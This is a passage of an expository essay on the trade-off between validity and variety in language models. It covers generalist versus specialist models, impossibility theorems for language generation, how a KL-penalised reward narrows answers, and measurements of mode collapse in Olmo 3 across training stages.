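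For example, suppose a specialist learns only from questions where the patient's age makes no difference, so it does not distinguish children from adults. It then receives questions about doses, where the next word is "half" 90% of the time for a child and 10% of the time for an adult. If children and adults are equally common, the best it can do is give "half" a probability of 50%. Its loss is 1 bit per answer, compared with 0.47 bits for a model that distinguishes the two. The difference, 0.53 bits, is its excess loss.

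The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the generalist has zero excess loss. For a fixed way of grouping the states, the excess loss on the mixture is the average of the excess losses on the separate tasks. None of these can be negative, so if the average is zero, each of them is zero. But a small average doesn't guarantee a small loss on every task. A generalist with an average excess loss of 0.01 bits over a hundred tasks could have an excess loss of 1 bit on one task and none on the others, and a good specialist would easily beat it on that task.

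The theorem doesn't show that any real generalist reaches zero excess loss. Suppose doses depend only on which of two age groups a patient is in, and dietary advice only on whether the patient has diabetes. A specialist in either subject needs to distinguish two groups of patients, while a generalist needs to distinguish four. If a network has room for only two groups, only the specialists can reach zero excess loss. A larger network might solve this, but broader training data also increase the number of distinctions a model must make, so Dalla Riva treats whether a model is large enough for its data as an empirical question.

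Even if we grant the assumption, a generalist can at best match a perfect specialist on the specialist's own task. A team of perfect specialists would do equally well if a router always sent each question to the right one. The generalist has an advantage when the router chooses the wrong specialist, or when a question requires knowledge from two fields.

The theorem also assumes that a model makes the best possible use of every distinction it has, which real models may not do. It covers one fixed model that responds to different prompts, including a mixture of experts, but not a model fine-tuned separately for each task, which is a common way to adapt a foundation model. Dalla Riva notes that a model could preserve every relevant distinction and still mislead its users. The experiments used tiny models trained on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*,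 and Dalla Riva only predicts that generalists will have an advantage at larger scale.

### Ideas, checks and handovers

Another argument for one model is that a hard problem needs the idea and its check in the same context (the text a model can draw on as it writes). Someone working on a proof tries a step, sees exactly where it fails and uses the failure to choose the next step. A model can do the same within a single chain of reasoning. A separate checking model would have to explain the failure in a message, and a bare verdict of "wrong" would give the first model little to work with.

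Each handover can also lose information. If the second model sees only a summary, it can't recover a detail that the summary left out. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality: if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then $I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$, where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If each handover preserves 95% of the important details, about 77% survive five handovers and 60% survive ten. Developers can avoid much of this loss by giving every model the original material, although each model then has more to read.

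But less information doesn't always produce worse results. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), four arrangements of AI agents tried to find the same formula for water waves. The problem was difficult because the formula is a different polynomial in different frequency ranges. A single agent in one session returned an expression that hid these changes. A "principal investigator" with one student found formulas for separate ranges, but they failed in a new range. Both teams with two students, one of which also had a separate verifier, found and checked a complete formula. In one run, one student explored different ranges while the other looked for a common pattern.

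This is weak evidence against the claim that an idea and its check must share a context. It concerns a single formula, and the arrangements differed in the tasks the agents chose as well as in the number of agents.

Some handovers are designed to leave out information. For example, Singer and Garzino Demo's separate groups of models see only each other's finished work. A reviewer who hasn't read a persuasive but faulty argument can't be misled by it. Singer and Garzino Demo also think that a manager model can keep a long project on topic when a single model would drift.

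The argument from shared context supports using one context, which is different from using one model. A single model working in several sessions has to pass information between them, just as separate models do.

### Whether better training could remove the conflict

At a meeting with developers in late January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the future to belong mostly to "very good general purpose models" and thought that a model intended for coding should write well too. Someone had asked why GPT-5.2 wrote less well than the older GPT-4.5. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding and had neglected writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

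Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), a summary of the recording, reports that Altman called intelligence "a surprisingly fungible thing". He also thought that a model able to produce scientific insights could produce insights about new products, given slightly different training and different software around it.

Altman's remarks are a forecast by someone whose company sells general models. His own example also counts against a strong reading of "fungible", because if ability carried over freely from coding to writing, OpenAI's work on coding should have improved its models' writing too. By good writing he meant clear thought rather than beautiful prose, and clear thought is closer to rigour than to creativity.

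His account fits a milder view better. On this view, present models do sacrifice some abilities for others, but only because of what their developers choose to train, and better training could remove the conflict. Dalla Riva's mathematics gives this view some support. Let $\sigma^2$ measure how much the difference between two world states affects a model's predictions, averaged over its training data. If a developer replaces a share α of the original data with new tasks, the result is

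$$\sigma^2_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{new}}.$$

As long as some of the original data remain, new tasks can weaken an old distinction but can't reduce it to zero.

A model with limited capacity might still lose a distinction that the new tasks don't use. Suppose a model learns only distinctions that score above 0.10 on average across its training data. The difference between valid and invalid proofs scores 0.02 in the original data and 0.50 in the new tasks, so the model learns it once the new tasks make up more than a sixth of the data. The difference between two poetic metres scores 0.11 in the original data and zero in the new tasks, so its average falls to about 0.09 at that point and the model loses it. The developer could prevent this by including some poetry in the new tasks, a remedy that should work if the milder view is right. But if the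 model has no spare capacity, keeping the metres may mean losing something else.

This calculation can't settle what happens to creativity, because it covers only the distinctions a model can make. A model might recognise a hundred poetic metres but still write in the same one every time. Preference training and reinforcement learning also optimise for goals other than predicting text, so the equation is only a rough guide to their effects.

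### Bold in one run and careful in the next

Supporters of a general model can answer Singer and Garzino Demo that accuracy and innovation trade off at most within a single run, since the same model can be bold in one session and careful in the next. According to Stellar Moments, Altman described scientists who use a model as "unlimited postdocs" to explore about twenty problems at once. But the scientists choose which directions to pursue, so the example shows that one model can supply breadth, not that it can also supply judgement.

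The answer also weakens the argument from shared context. A critic working in a new session can judge the idea afresh, but it no longer has all the information behind the idea. Staying in the same session keeps that information but may also keep the assumptions that led to the mistake. Users can choose whichever suits the task, but they can't get the full benefit of both.

Singer and Garzino Demo reply that a model's own critics share its blind spots, because they draw on the same probabilities that produced the error. How much this matters depends on where the errors come from. Suppose a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, half through gaps in its knowledge and half through careless slips. If a second model with different gaps acts as the critic and catches 90% of all these errors, 2 remain. If the model's own critic catches 90% of the slips but none of the errors caused by gaps, 11 remain.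 Self-criticism still helps, but much less than a second model. If only one of the 20 errors came from a gap, the model's own critic would leave about 3, and a second model might not be worth the trouble.

Dalla Riva's work supports the rejoinder less than it first appears to. If a fixed model can't distinguish two states in any possible context, no prompt can make it do so, but this is true by definition and doesn't establish how many of a model's errors are of this kind. Including the relevant handbook page in the prompt might fill a gap in the model's knowledge, as might a search or a calculation. Better tools can therefore address some of a single model's blind spots, and a second model helps with the rest only if its blind spots are different.

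### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides differ on several questions that evidence or proof could help to settle:

- Does producing only correct answers necessarily reduce their variety, or does this depend on the task and the method?
- Is the loss of variety during post-training the price of greater accuracy, or a side effect that developers could avoid?
- Does training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless reduce its other abilities?
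- Can better training and prompting make one model both creative and rigorous enough to work without a partner?
- Do specialists outperform general models in their own fields when both have similar resources?
- Do different models make different enough mistakes to catch each other's errors?
- Do teams lose more through handovers than they gain from working in separate contexts?
- Are many narrow systems easier to control than one general system, or do they become just as risky when they work together?

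## Whether valid and varied output conflict in principle

Computer scientists have proved that a system that learns only from correct examples often cannot both avoid every error and still be able to produce every correct output. This is the closest thing to a proof that no system could be both varied and correct. But the proofs concern an idealised game, and their conclusions depend heavily on what counts as varied.

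### Generating from an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. Both players have the same numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its members one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every member. After each example, the generator must output a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the generator whether its output was correct. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the target.

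For example, suppose the candidates are sets of whole numbers. One candidate contains every whole number, including negatives. Each of the others contains every number from some starting point upwards, such as 7, 0 or −1,000. The adversary reveals 12, then 5, then 9. The target might start at 5 or at −1,000, or it might have no starting point. The generator can't determine which, but 13 belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. If the generator always outputs a number larger than any it has seen, it never makes a mistake.

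Naming the target is much harder than generating from it. Mark Gold introduced the naming version of the game in 1967 and proved that no method succeeds on every list of candidates, even when the languages are simple. Dana Angluin later established exactly which lists allow naming. In the example, no finite set of numbers can rule out that the target starts at the smallest number seen so far. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every numbered list.

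### Why the safe method narrows its range

At step *t*, their method considers the first *t* candidates and keeps only those that contain every example seen so far. A remaining candidate is "critical" if it lies inside every remaining candidate that comes before it on the list. The critical candidates therefore form a chain, each inside the one before.

The target eventually joins this chain and stays there, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole target is eliminated once the adversary reveals a member it lacks, as the adversary eventually must. The generator can't determine which link of the chain is the target, but every later link lies inside the target, so the method always draws its output from the last link.

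This makes the method safe, but can also make it very narrow. Let candidate 0 be all the positive whole numbers. For each *n* ≥ 1, let candidate *n* consist of the numbers from 1 to 2*n* and all multiples of $2^n$. Suppose the target is candidate 0 and the adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on. After ten examples, the last critical candidate is number 5, which contains the numbers up to 10 and the multiples of 32, so the generator outputs 32. After twenty examples, the last critical candidate is number 10, and the output is 1,024. Every output is correct, but the generator now draws on about one in 1,024 of the available numbers, and this share falls towards zero as the adversary reveals more examples.

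The method is cautious because, after ten examples, 11 would be a correct output if the target were candidate 0 but a mistake if it were candidate 5. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the method's early errors to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse. They left open whether a better method could avoid both.

### The proof that full breadth is out of reach

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists of candidates, no method in a very large class can reliably achieve both validity and breadth. A trained generator is valid if every string it could produce belongs to the target, and it has breadth if those strings include every member of the target that it has not already seen. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that only outputs "I am a language model" never outputs anything false, and a program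 that can output any string has breadth. But if Gold's naming task is impossible for a list of candidates, no generator in the class reliably achieves both properties on that list, however much data it receives.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a generator did achieve both. Its range, together with the examples, would then match the target exactly, so we could test whether a string belonged to the target by checking whether the generator could produce it. We could then go down the list and pick the first candidate that agreed with the generator on the first thousand strings, then on the first two thousand, and so on. Each wrong candidate would eventually disagree with the generator and be ruled out, while the target never would. We would then have identified the target, which is impossible for these lists.

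The argument requires that a computer can check whether the generator could produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this is possible for any generator that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each. The result therefore covers today's large language models, as well as models that consult another model or run code.

The same researchers then removed the restriction in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), proving the result for every possible generator, including ones that no computer could run. In the proof, the adversary changes its plan in response to the generator, and the whole-number example shows how.

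1. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the target started at 0. To succeed on that target, the generator must at some point have exactly the remaining numbers from 0 upwards as its range, which excludes −1.
2. At that moment the adversary reveals −1 and carries on upwards, as if the target started at −1. It waits until the generator's range excludes −2, then reveals −2, and so on.
3. If the generator ever fails to settle, the adversary stops changing its plan, and the generator has failed on the current target. If it settles every time, the adversary ends up revealing every whole number. The target was then the full set, and the generator wrongly excluded part of it infinitely often.

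Full breadth is possible exactly when the list meets Angluin's condition. Every candidate must have a finite subset, its "tell-tale", that is not contained in any other candidate lying strictly inside the first. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of whole numbers is contained in the candidate that starts at its smallest member. If that member is −50, for example, the candidate that starts at −50 contains the finite set and lies strictly inside the set of all whole numbers.

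Letting the generator miss a finite number of strings helps a little. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. Full breadth is impossible here, but the generator can leave out the smallest number it hasn't yet seen and include all the other unseen ones. From some point on, it makes no mistakes and misses at most one number. Many lists of candidates fail even this easier test, including the list of all regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. The allowance also stops helping if the generator must eventually settle on a fixed range. In the whole-number example, if the target is all the positive whole numbers, the omitted number keeps changing forever.

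### Examples of what is wrong

All of these results assume that the generator receives only correct examples. If it also receives strings labelled as outside the target, it can achieve validity and full breadth for every numbered list. In the whole-number example, the generator can use the full set as its range until it receives a number labelled as wrong. If the target starts at −5, the label on −6 rules out the full set and any range that starts below −5.

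Kalavasis and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for training on feedback after the base model is complete. Preference training and checkable rewards both give a model information about bad outputs as well as good ones. The result therefore counts against the view that validity and variety must conflict. But it doesn't show that current methods use this information to preserve variety, and the measured collapse in the variety of Olmo 3's answers suggests they don't.

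### How much breadth is enough

Few users need a system that can produce every correct output, so later work measures what share of the target a generator covers. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) summarise their earlier results on this in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*. They rank the target's members in a fixed order, for instance by importance, and measure what fraction of the first *n* the generator eventually outputs as *n* grows. For every numbered list of possible targets, there is a generator that stops making mistakes and covers at least half of the target.

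Even a generator that knew the target in advance could guarantee no more than half, because the adversary can reveal strings before the generator outputs them, and these no longer count as new. If the generator may output nine strings for each example instead of one, this limit rises from a half to nine tenths. By this measure, not knowing the target does not lower the best possible guarantee, and the conflict between validity and breadth disappears.

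An overall share can hide large gaps, though. Suppose a generator leaves out 10 numbers in a row near a thousand, 100 near a million, 1,000 near a billion, and so on. Its overall share barely changes, but the gaps keep getting longer. A language model could similarly cover most of what people write but cover little of a particular topic or style. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure the share a generator covers within every sufficiently large region, treating strings as points in a space, much as embeddings do.

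On this stricter measure, the conflict returns for some lists. When the strings lie along a line, the best possible guarantee ranges from zero to a half, depending on the candidates, but a single generator achieves the best guarantee for every target. In two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible on one target may have to fall short of the best guarantee on another, so its designer must decide which targets matter most.

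Specialist generators, one for each kind of target, would help only if something indicated which of them to use, and a single generator could use that indication too.

### A perfect checker cannot judge value

Creativity requires value as well as variety, and a correct output can be worthless. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, study this problem in mathematics, where AI systems now produce statements and a program called a proof checker confirms that they follow from the axioms. To illustrate it, they wrote a short script that generated an imposing equation involving the Gamma function, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function. The checker accepted the equation at once, although it reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

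In their version of the game, the valuable statements form an unknown set inside the larger set of valid ones. The generator can use the checker to test any statement for validity. It also receives the existing literature, which contains a share α of the valuable statements. Each new output is false, trivial (valid but worthless) or valuable.

With a checker, a generator can produce every valid statement, and so everything valuable, without ever asserting anything false. For some lists of candidates, no generator can do this without a checker. The checker in effect replaces false outputs with trivial ones, but it doesn't help separate trivial statements from valuable ones. If two sets of statements are both valid, the checker accepts everything in both, so its answers can't be used to identify the valuable set.

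Li and colleagues then calculate what share of the valuable statements a generator can guarantee to cover. For one specially constructed family of candidates, the share is α/2 if the generator outputs only finitely many trivial statements and 1 − α/2 if it may keep producing them forever, where α is the fraction of valuable statements recorded in the literature. If the literature records half of them, the two shares are 25% and 75%. If it records a tenth, they are 5% and 95%.

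In their worked example, which again uses numbers, the valuable statements are either all the even numbers from 0 upwards or only every second one: 2, 6, 10 and so on. The adversary reveals only numbers from the smaller set, so both possibilities remain open. The generator spends most rounds on the smaller set, whose numbers are valuable in either case. On rounds 1, 4, 9 and 16 it tries 0, 4, 8 and 12. If the larger set is the right one, these are valuable results that would never have appeared in the literature; otherwise they are trivial. A generator that gave up after a fixed number of such attempts would never reach the remaining multiples of 4.

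On the same schedule, a million rounds include only 1,000 of these attempts, or 0.1%, and the share keeps falling, so "flood" is a misleading word. But because the attempts are so rare, progress is slow. In a simulation where the literature recorded a third of what was valuable, the generator needed 45 million rounds to cover 83% of the first 10,000 valuable statements.

The exact figures apply only to families built like this one, although Li and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for every numbered list. They also treat value as an unknown set and don't try to define it. They suggest keeping an archive of everything the system proves and publishing a selection from it. The archive may contain what mathematicians want, but someone still has to find it. A better proof checker won't help with that, because the ability to choose has to come from examples of valuable work.

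### Whether a team can escape these limits

A team of models is also a generator. Suppose its members produce $g_1(S), \ldots, g_m(S)$ after seeing the examples $S$. The team's output depends only on $S$, whether the members' outputs are combined by a vote, a debate, a manager's decision or any other rule. The general impossibility theorem covers every generator whose output depends only on $S$, so it applies to the team as it does to one model. If the members learned from different examples, the team can use the combined set, but so could a single generator that had learned from all of it.

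Combining two successful specialists can produce a failure. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Hanneke and colleagues, who found two collections of languages that each allow generation, although their union does not. This can happen only if at least one collection is uncountable (too large for even an infinite numbered list). A specialist could succeed on each collection, but no rule for combining the two specialists would always work without some other indication of which collection the target language came from.

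Voting has a related weakness, which Kalavasis and colleagues encountered when they tried to combine several runs of a generator. If seven runs produce seven different correct strings and three produce the same incorrect one, the incorrect string wins. Voting is easier when the task is to name the target, because correct runs can give the same answer.

What changes the limits is the information that reaches the system, as this table shows.

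| Information available | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Correct examples only | Valid output for every numbered list, but full breadth only where Angluin's condition holds |
| Correct examples and labelled mistakes | Validity and full breadth for every numbered list |
| A limited number of answers about whether particular strings belong to the target | Nothing more than correct examples alone |
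| An unlimited number of such answers | More than correct examples alone |
| A checker for a wider set of valid strings | Coverage of everything valuable without false outputs, but no help in judging value |
| Another model with the same examples | Nothing more than one model |

In this theory, dividing the work helps only if it adds a new source of information, such as a proof checker, an experiment, a person's judgement or data that the other members lacked. As in the argument from blind spots, a critic with the same training as the proposer adds no information.

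A team of models might still make better use of the same information. The theorems assume that every generator has unlimited computing power, so they leave out careless mistakes, many of which a second model or a second run of the same model could correct. They therefore show that organisation alone can't make up for a lack of information, but not that a team is useless in practice.

### How far the theorems apply to real models

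The theorems rule out complete coverage, which is a much stronger requirement than variety. The cautious generator in the whole-number example outputs only numbers larger than any it has seen, so it lacks breadth, but it never runs out of new and correct outputs. The theorems do not rule out a model that gives a user ten different correct proofs or a hundred good stories. The claim that output cannot be both valid and varied, in the everyday sense of "varied", remains unproved.

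The impossibility theorems also define breadth by which outputs a generator can produce, regardless of how often it produces them. A language model can in principle produce any string unless the software around it cuts off unlikely tokens. Without that cutoff, it has full breadth and fails the test of validity, even if it gives the same answer 999 times in a thousand. Diversity collapse changes how a model spreads its probability across outputs, so it doesn't affect breadth under this strict definition.

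The results also describe the worst case. They guarantee that a generator fails on some target in the list, but that target may not be the one that matters, and they give no bound on when the failure occurs. Real training text isn't chosen by an adversary, and it contains some negative examples, because people write down which claims are myths and which proofs are wrong.

Kalavasis and colleagues discuss a theorem by Kalai and Vempala that is closer to practice because it gives a rate of error. Under some assumptions about the data, a model's rate of hallucination is at least

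$$\hat{R} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, Mis measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies, and *n* is the number of training examples. If 5% of facts appear only once among a million examples, a model whose probabilities match the true frequencies must hallucinate at least 4.9% of the time. A model can get below this figure if it departs from those frequencies, for instance by avoiding rare facts. It then makes fewer errors but also covers less.

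### A weaker conflict in the training objective

Another source of conflict is the objective of reinforcement learning, which combines the reward with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That starting model is usually the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning, as Srivastava and Aggarwal explain. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that this reference version gives to answer *y*, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward. Training then looks for the probabilities *p* that maximise

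$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far *p* has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best *p*, define

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z$ minus β times the KL divergence of *p* from $p^*$. The first of these terms doesn't depend on *p*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

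Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first two have a reward of 1.0 and the third has a reward of 0.9. The last column of the table gives the effective number of answers, which would equal the Vendi score if the three answers had nothing in common.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
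| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.80 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 51.9% | 31.1% | 17.0% | 2.73 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 57.2% | 34.3% | 8.4% | 2.45 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 62.4% | 37.4% | 0.17% | 1.96 |

At β = 0.02, an answer that is nearly as good as the others almost vanishes. The reason is that the reward enters the formula through an exponential. For any two answers *a* and *b*,

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

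A reward gap of 0.1 divided by 0.02 is 5, and $e^5$ is about 148, so the third answer becomes 148 times rarer relative to the other two. This happens even if training works perfectly and the rewards are accurate. If the gap is only noise in the reward model, the developer loses a good answer without improving quality.

The formula also implies that the first two answers, which have equal rewards, keep their ratio of five to three whatever the value of β. Training therefore doesn't change how common equally good answers are relative to each other. If supervised fine-tuning has already made one of them rare, it stays rare relative to the others.

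The conflict between valid and varied output depends on the reward, and some rewards allow both. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. A reference model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, and wrong answers the other 40% of the time. At β = 0.02, the optimal model gives the same three answers 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. Accuracy rises from 60% to nearly 100%, and the correct answers keep their relative proportions.

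A developer could even make the answers equally likely by adding a small bonus for rarity. In the case in the table, rewards of about 1.014, 1.024 and 1.032 would give each answer a third of the probability at β = 0.02. The developer would have to decide that the third answer is good enough to keep, and would need a reward that doesn't also favour rare nonsense.

The formula gives the optimum of the objective, but actual training may stop well short of it. A model that learns from a limited number of its own attempts may never produce a rare correct answer, and then training cannot reinforce that answer. Practical training can therefore lose variety even when the optimum for the same reward would preserve it.

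## What training does to variety and accuracy

A reward that scores all correct answers equally can, in principle, make a model more accurate without narrowing its choice among them. But post-training removed about two-thirds of the variety in the answers of Olmo 3, the model family with the most detailed evidence. Its developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the variety disappeared and how much of it was mistakes.

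### The argument over mode collapse

The pseudonymous researcher janus drew attention to the problem in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which compares two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which had been trained further to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that the question had no single answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When the models were asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

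Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the answers, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, because absurd tokens became more likely along with the sensible ones. Some prompts did increase variety. When text-davinci-002 had to imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's.

The behaviour janus described in the post was real, but janus originally attributed it to RLHF. Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a prominent correction. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", apparently fine-tuning on highly rated answers.

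*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. This model did not give 97 unusually often, and across four prompts asking for random numbers, neither the base model nor the trained models gave consistently more varied answers. Readers pointed out that davinci was not the base model for either trained model, which weakens both this comparison and janus's.

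One reader objected that the test measured only the probabilities for a single number, whereas a model can vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding party, as one RLHF model had done. The reader suggested using embeddings to compare the meanings of whole texts. The test's author had tried this and given up because the embeddings placed similar texts far apart.

Later studies mostly found that post-training reduces variety, but they disagreed about which stage was responsible. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across different prompts. In 2025, West and Potts found that base models beat their aligned versions at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. Other teams blamed DPO or supervised fine-tuning. These teams used different models, data and tasks, so their results couldn't separate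 the effect of a training method from the effect of the data.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate them. They tested thirteen versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on fifteen tasks that included mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. Each model gave sixteen answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each training stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks.

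| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same three stages but lost their variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, because Think was trained on solutions from only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think version that had already lost most of its variety, and it recovered a median of 40% of the loss. But Instruct's data also left out written reasoning and added examples of using software tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources. Both models end up with about the same variety, which suggests that broader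 data delayed the loss rather than preventing it.

The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. For stories, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the embedding distance fell by 63%, from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, and sixteen from Think to fewer than three. A test of single tokens would miss this kind of sameness. Yet the AI judge nearly always preferred the more uniform stories.

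The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety, but this may be only because reinforcement learning changed most of them very little. They answered 50–61% of the GSM8K questions correctly with one attempt at each, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories did no better than the base model's.

The exception is a version that trained on code for longer. It solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model, and its answers were as varied overall as the base model's. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from learning the expected answer format, since the base model's accuracy is 18% in another of the study's tables.

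Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. This did not restore variety on most tasks. They report that it never did, but their table shows an exception for summaries. On Reddit posts, the embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring them to human-written ones 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

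### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Some of the variety lost in training consisted of mistakes, so losing it does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues estimate how much by comparing the fall in variety across all answers with the fall across correct ones. On GSM8K, the distance between all answers fell by 0.094 from the base model to Instruct, while the distance between correct answers fell by 0.061. By this measure, about 65% of the fall reflects a narrower range of right answers, and the rest the removal of wrong ones.

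| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share due to fewer kinds of right answer (calculated from these figures) | Share the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following rules about format) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 0.146–0.198 to 0.057–0.101 | 0.119–0.145 to 0.057–0.087 | 60–70% | 57–64% |
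| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The large disagreement on MBPP may mean that the study swapped the two shares, since 62 and 38 add up to 100. The results are clearer at the extremes, starting with HumanEval, where nearly all the lost variety was in wrong programs. A separate measure of program structure supports this, with Instruct's correct solutions differing from each other about as much as the base model's (0.593 and 0.590). On IFEval, at the other extreme, training mostly removed acceptable answers.

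The method can compare correct answers only on problems that a model solved at least twice, and for a weak model these are probably the easier problems. Another weakness is that HumanEval and IFEval overlapped with Olmo 3's training data.

Still, the split helps to answer whether a model must lose variety to become more accurate. Some loss is unavoidable and welcome, because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers. Giving fewer kinds of right answer doesn't by itself make a model more accurate. It may be a side effect of the training that does, but a better method could in principle avoid it.

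No one can make this split for stories, because there is no agreed test of a correct story. The judge's verdicts suggest that many of the base model's stories were poor, but they can't show how many good ones were lost as well.

### What the loss means for voting

Karouzos and colleagues link the base model's much larger gain from majority voting to the variety among its correct answers. They compare RL-Zero-Math and Think (without its written reasoning), which each got about 49% on a set of algebra problems. RL-Zero-Math had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while Think gained 7.

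The link between varied correct solutions and the benefit of voting is probably indirect, since correct solutions all end in the same number and count as votes for the same answer whatever method they use. Voting helps when a model's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers, and varied correct solutions may be a sign that they are.

The practical cost depends on the task:

- On GSM8K it is small, because Think hardly needs a vote.
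- On HumanEval, users can run each program against tests instead of voting, and the variety lost there was mostly useless anyway.
- On IFEval there is no single answer to vote for. A user who wants several acceptable versions of a text simply has fewer to choose from.

Post-training's worst result is on CRUXEval, where a model predicts what a program will output. With one answer, Instruct got 18.0% right, barely more than the base model's 16.4%. Voting raised the base model's score to 36.0% but Instruct's only to 21.0%, so post-training removed most of the benefit of voting.

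The same task also shows a limit of the embeddings. Instruct's sixteen answers are nearly identical by embedding distance (0.062), yet at least one of the sixteen was correct on 76% of the problems. The answers must have differed in ways that affected correctness, perhaps by a digit that hardly changes an embedding.

### Reinforcement learning and many attempts

Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Base models overtook the trained ones when both got many attempts at each problem, which suggests that training makes models more reliable but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

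Suppose a base model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, and training lowers this to 0.1%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving it at least once, while the trained model has a 23% chance. If training also makes the model much more reliable on easier problems, it will still solve more problems overall than the base model when each gets a single attempt per problem.

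Allowing so many attempts also rewards guessing. A model that picks uniformly at random from a hundred possible answers has a 92% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts, without understanding the problem. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would reduce this effect. Guessing matters less for programs, which are hard to get right by luck.

The effect may also depend on how the developer trains the model. Karouzos and colleagues give scores for Olmo 3 after DPO and again after the reinforcement learning that followed.

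| Model and task | One answer, before and after | Any of 16, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, algebra | 51.4% to 70.8% | 81.6% to 81.2% |
| Instruct, geometry | 23.0% to 42.6% | 54.9% to 63.3% |
| Instruct, MBPP | 32.9% to 37.8% | 53.6% to 53.2% |
| Think, MBPP | 40.6% to 44.1% | 52.8% to 58.0% |

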